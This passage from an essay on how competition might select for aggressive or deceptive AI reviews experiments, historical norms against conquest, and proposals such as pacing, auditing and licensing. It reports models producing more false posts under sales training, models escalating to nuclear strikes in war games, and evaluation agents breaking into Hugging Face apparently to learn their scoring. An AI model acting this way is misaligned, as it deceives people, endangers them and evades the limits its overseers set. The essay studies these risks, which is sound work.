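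Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most striking increase was in false information in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by up to 57%, but only from 0.9% of pitches to 1.4%, which would still add about 5,200 misleading pitches per million. False information in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the second method.

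As in the arithmetic market, nobody asked for the harmful behaviour, which increased alongside something people did reward. But El and Zou's experiment eliminated the losing messages and kept the model that wrote them, changing it through training. A company could end up with a model like this by training it to sell, even if it had no competitors. The company could also retrain the model on a better measure without any firm failing.

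### Language models in war games

None of these agents could start a war. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states, but the same models play throughout, whatever happens to their states. These experiments therefore measure what models do in a crisis rather than what competition would select.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on five models, all now old. In each game, eight agents using the same model each governed a nation for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, so it took 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one strike.

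In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting aims, and they say the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

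*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, each side declared an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The one exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. No player ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

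All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Two of these cases were partly accidental, because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate technical failures and unauthorised action. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less than all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. The table shows the games between different models:

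| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to escalate against it safely, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that safety training had made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate but had not ruled out escalation, though he could not test this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

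In Payne's tournament, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne did not replace losing models with winners, but these results hint that if losing states switched to the winner's model, the presence of a deadline would determine which model spread. Restraint did badly there, but every game produced a winner, however many nuclear weapons the players had used. In the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, bold states lost their advantage when war did enough damage to both sides.

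An earlier tournament came closer to testing selection. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play an evolutionary version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. By Payne's account, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously in hostile environments. The results are useful evidence about which habits win, although choosing between cooperation and betrayal is very different from running an army.

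League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, doubt that these war games reveal a fixed tendency in the models. They ran their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but the game escalated to nuclear use when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives cause the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, blame training texts that contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

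League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say their results do not show which of the two explanations is right. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and either difference might matter. If objectives drive escalation, two armies with the same model could behave very differently, and selection would act mainly on their orders. If training texts drive it, armies with the same model would share the tendency to escalate, leaving fewer differences between them for selection to act on.

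A language model may also serve as the referee. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each turn, and its description was included in what the players read next. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that this kind of refereeing can cause an open-ended game to escalate. Matlin argues that such games are useful for exposing faults in AI agents, but should not inform military plans or policy without a documented case that they are safe to rely on.

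The causes of agents' behaviour are even harder to trace outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how the evaluation scored them. This motive could have come from training that rewards high scores, from the agents' instructions, or from the example of other agents. The case does not show which of these was responsible, nor does it show that breaking into computers had helped any earlier agents to spread.

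### Selection by conquest

None of these experiments combines inheritance with war. To find out whether conquest leads to aggression or power-seeking, researchers would need a population of organisations, each with several agents working under one written doctrine. For example, 40 organisations could each hold territory on a map and decide every round whether to build, trade, arm, form alliances, give way or attack. An ordinary program should decide the battles, because a language model in that role could make the simulated world more violent through its descriptions.

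When an organisation's last territory was conquered, its doctrine would disappear, and a new organisation would take over the land with an altered copy of the victor's doctrine. The agents would need to know that they could fight, but not that the winners' doctrines would be copied. They should carry no memories from one generation to the next, and the model that alters the doctrines should not see who won. Otherwise the agents or the model could adapt on purpose.

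Several versions would be needed to tell selection from the other explanations:

| Version | What happens to doctrines | What a rise in aggression would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Altered copies of the victors' doctrines replace those of the conquered | Selection, if the rise is larger than under random replacement |
| Random replacement | Researchers remove and copy doctrines at random, at the same rate | A bias in how the model rewrites doctrines |
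| Revision | Defeated organisations survive and rewrite their own doctrines | Deliberate adaptation to competition |

Every few generations, researchers should take doctrines out of the population and run them through the same crises against the same opponents. If the later doctrines start more fights in these tests than the original ones did, the doctrines themselves have become more aggressive. Counting wars would not be enough, as Choi and Bowles's model showed. A peaceful doctrine may also lead to more fighting simply because its neighbours have become dangerous.

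Power-seeking needs a separate test, because a doctrine might win wars through good logistics alone. Researchers could give each organisation a limited job, such as guarding a bridge, and everything it needs for that job, then offer it extra weapons, territory or authority. If organisations descended from conquerors accepted these extras more often than both their ancestors and the organisations in the random version did, that would be evidence that conquest had selected for power-seeking.

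The experiment should also vary the conditions that mattered in the models of conflict, such as the attacker's losses, the effect of a first strike and the reliability of allies. Researchers would need several language models, since Vallinder and Hughes got opposite results from different ones. They would also need many runs, because organisations within a run share ancestors and a few early accidents can decide the outcome. Starting with equal numbers of aggressive and restrained doctrines would help. If the aggressive ones had a steady 10% advantage each round, they would make up about 92% of the population after 25 rounds.

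A well-funded research group should be able to afford dozens of runs of such an experiment, even with several agents in each organisation. The players in Payne's tournament wrote about 780,000 words, or roughly 1,200 per decision. At that rate, 40 organisations making one decision per round for 25 rounds would write about 1.2 million words. Having several agents in each organisation would multiply that total.

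## What could weaken or redirect the selection?

People who want to stop competition from spreading aggression or deception can change what success depends on, slow copying, protect losers from elimination, or control which variants may spread.

In the earlier example of 100 organisations, 5 aggressive ones with a 10% advantage needed about 31 rounds to become half the population. If careful design made aggressive organisations fifty times rarer at the start (1 in 1,000), they would need about 72 rounds. If their advantage were halved to 5% instead, they would need about 60. Lengthening each round from 90 days to 150 would stretch the original 31 rounds from under 8 years to nearly 13. All these changes only delay the takeover. If the advantage were removed altogether, aggression could spread only by luck.

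### The decline of conquest

In Schmookler's parable, aggressive societies have an advantage because they can conquer their neighbours. States have done this much less often since 1945, which makes that period the best historical case of people weakening selection by war.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. The world had about a third as many states then, so the same risk per state would now remove about one a year. About a quarter of all states in that period ended violently. Since 1945, attempts to absorb a whole recognised state have been rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out.

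Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Her count includes Paraguay after its defeat in 1870, although the country survived. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. Her figures therefore overstate how often war permanently removed a state, and they do not measure how often the victor's institutions replaced the loser's.

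Mark Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, also found that states had become much less likely to change borders by force. He connected this with a norm, or shared standard of proper conduct, against taking another state's territory. According to a reader's notes on the article, *Zacher* (2008), he said that there was "not a simple answer" to why the norm arose, and that two major groups of states supported it for different reasons.

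Dan Altman disputes how much the norm achieved. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that states still often tried to take parts of other states. Before 1945, an attacker typically started a war and occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and tries to avoid a war. Such seizures have not become rarer. Altman concludes that states mainly avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war, and that conquest declined because war did. His book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

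O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, gives another reason to doubt that a norm about territory explains everything. Peace treaties and declarations of war have declined too, and a norm about territory would not obviously cause that.

A state that loses an empty island keeps its government, army and laws, so small seizures do little to eliminate institutions. The army that carries them out may still reward aggression. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of the land usually cannot explain these seizures, and that many began with officers trying to advance their careers. Protecting states from conquest does not remove that incentive. The same incentive can also lead to war by mistake. The Dickey Center reports Altman's finding that many wars since 1945 began with a seizure whose planners had misjudged the response.

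Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a much larger challenge because Russia tried to capture an entire country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) called the norm "crumbling" and warned that other powers might be tempted if Russia kept some of the land, especially with international recognition. Fazal had argued in 2022 that accepting a limited conquest might do more lasting damage than rejecting a large one. The norm never reliably protected small pieces of territory, and as of 2026 it is also under strain in protecting whole states, where it used to be strongest.

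### Selected, imposed or chosen?

Elimination can't have done much to spread the norm of respecting borders after 1945. States that followed the norm would have had to outlast those that didn't, and very few states of either kind died. Imitation is more plausible, because newly independent states wrote similar commitments into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity.

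But African states also had their own reasons for accepting their colonial borders. In 2022, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, said they had done so "not because our borders satisfied us" but because they wanted peace. A speech given decades later is weak evidence of the founders' motives, though the policy made sense for countries whose borders cut across so many peoples.

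In *State Death*, Fazal puts more weight on the United States, which she argues imposed the norm on others. The United States came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies and helped write the norm into the UN Charter. It had finished its own expansion across North America, so it had little to lose from a ban on conquest. The war thus affected which governments could write the rules, and those governments wrote them on purpose.

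If the norm depends on American power, it should weaken when that power or American preferences change, as Fazal warned. If many states uphold it for their own reasons, it could survive those changes. Paul Hensel and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (2009). The norm's strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted it, not from the treaties themselves. Treaties that banned only violent territorial gains were even associated with more conflict.

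Conquest may also have become less worthwhile. Fazal mentions nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers more dangerous, and trade, which gave countries access to foreign resources without fighting. In the hawk-dove game, nuclear weapons make injury worse and trade makes the prize less valuable, and both changes reduce the share of hawks. If these changes explain most of the decline in conquest, a norm alone would be a poor model for restraining AI.

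Protection from conquest has also done harm. It spares badly governed states as well as peaceful ones. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders let rulers of weak states neglect their own defence. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to guard the frontier. Ann Hironaka found that the norm against conquest also contributed to long civil wars, because outside powers prolonged them instead of taking territory.

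### Can one company change the race?

AI developers face a similar problem, because a company that slows down may lose its place to others. Suppose five developers start at the same size, and four of them grow 10% more each quarter than the fifth, which follows a permanent safety rule. The fifth developer's market share falls from 20% to about 10% in two years, and its rule has not changed what the market rewards. If instead all five grew by 10% a quarter and one paused once for six weeks, its share would slip to about 19% and stay there.

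The restrained company can affect the selection only if others respond to its example. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If safety attracts enough talented staff or customers to offset the competitive disadvantage it creates, rivals have a reason to copy it.

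A company can change what success depends on by adopting a practice that rivals copy, but the evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and rivals will probably copy a practice that is easy to adopt sooner than one that delays their products. He also concedes that a leading company makes the others move faster, which adds to the speed he worries about.

Investors may reward AI companies that don't slow down. Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI spoke in favour of slowing development. AI shares fell that week, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

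### The White House accord

A joint commitment avoids part of this problem, because every company that signs accepts the same burden. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

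- technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

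The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord gives companies no reason to meet its deadlines beyond the risk of embarrassment. Developers outside the six, including those in China, have made no commitments under it.

If companies hire their own auditors, strict auditors could also lose clients to lenient ones, and leniency would then spread even if no auditor were dishonest. Developers would then have an incentive to look safe, much as large penalties rewarded pretence in Lo and Zhao's model. Publishing the auditors' findings, or having someone else assign the auditors, would weaken that incentive. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

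### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic has also tried slowing down by itself. In November 2026, it announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

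He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the worldwide delay. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research.

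Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay could make Anthropic lose its position while hardly affecting when somebody builds a dangerous system. On these figures, any larger effect would have to come from other companies or governments following Anthropic's example.

A waiting period could do more, because it slows each generation. Amodei proposes a law barring developers from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The table gives estimates of how long such waits would delay three milestones. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

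| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other. They also assume that the waiting period continues while AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

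Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

Slower copying does not by itself change the direction of selection, but it helps if people use the time to find and remove dangerous variants before they reproduce. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls, and he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

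In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. One signatory adds that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The main difficulty with a pause is verification. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. The company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and said he thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

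Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much restraint is needed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

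### Controlling what may spread

Hendrycks proposes three ways to counter the selection he fears. Developers could design AI agents' motives carefully, people could limit what agents can do, and institutions could encourage cooperation.

Well-designed motives reduce the number of harmful agents at the start, but as the opening calculation showed, this only delays their spread if they still have an advantage. Limits on action work better if they apply to everyone. In the earlier example of lawbreaking agents, doubling the chance of a fine made obedience more profitable, whereas a limit that only one company accepts puts that company at a disadvantage. Cooperative institutions can help the most because they can remove the advantage itself, as a reliable defensive alliance does when it makes attacks unprofitable. However, they are also the hardest to build because the rivals must first agree.

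Müller and colleagues favour central human control over AI reproduction, the condition on which selection depends most. But licensing cannot recall the copies of publicly available models that people already have. Suppose unlicensed copies start as only 1% of all AI systems but multiply 50% faster per round than licensed ones. After about 11 rounds, they would make up half of the total. A control system would therefore have to limit the growth of unlicensed copies as well as their initial number.

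Licensing AI models would not make them gentle, since an army could still license aggressive ones. Approving only a few models would weaken selection between the organisations that share them, but a fault in one model would affect all its users.

Amodei's proposed legislation is more modest. Each time companies began training a new frontier model or using one internally, they would have to assess its risks. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one meant only for internal use. Unsafe models would be less likely to spread, and the government would not have to plan what companies build.

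### Who restrains the controller?

A body that could stop companies and armies from competing would have to know what they were building and be able to overrule them. Whoever controlled it could use the same powers against political opponents or commercial rivals, or keep the best AI for themselves.

The theory of selection gives this worry more support. In the earlier example, competition between companies at least worked against the power-seeking managers, but a single global regulator would have no competitor. If power-seeking officials rose to the top, the regulator might serve their interests for a long time.

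One reply is to limit the body's power by law. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined process when blocking a model, so that they cannot act secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland thinks the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. He sees "many huge problems" with giving governments this power but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

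Another proposal, the AI Futures Project's plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. This addresses the fear of a single ruler but leaves more competitors. In the Chicago study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources among more firms shifted effort from safety to speed. The plan would therefore depend on limits that apply to every competitor.

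The norm against conquest is evidence that restraint can work to some extent without a world government. States upheld the norm through sanctions, alliances and refusal to recognise conquests, but they enforced it least against the most powerful states. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but none fought Russia directly in Ukraine, because Russia has nuclear weapons. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto a referral to the International Criminal Court for the crime of aggression. A similar arrangement for AI might restrain small developers while the most powerful states exempted themselves.

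Unrestrained competition can also concentrate power, as it usually did in the simulation by Johnson and colleagues. Anyone who objects to a strong regulator therefore has to compare it with the likely winner of that competition, who may be accountable to nobody.

A regulator that can only refuse permission is less dangerous than one that also builds and runs AI systems. But it would still need inspectors inside every major developer, and their access would be valuable to anyone who wanted to steal or seize control of a model. Dividing the work among inspectors from several countries would make a takeover harder, but would also give each country more chances to delay or block an inspection of its own companies.
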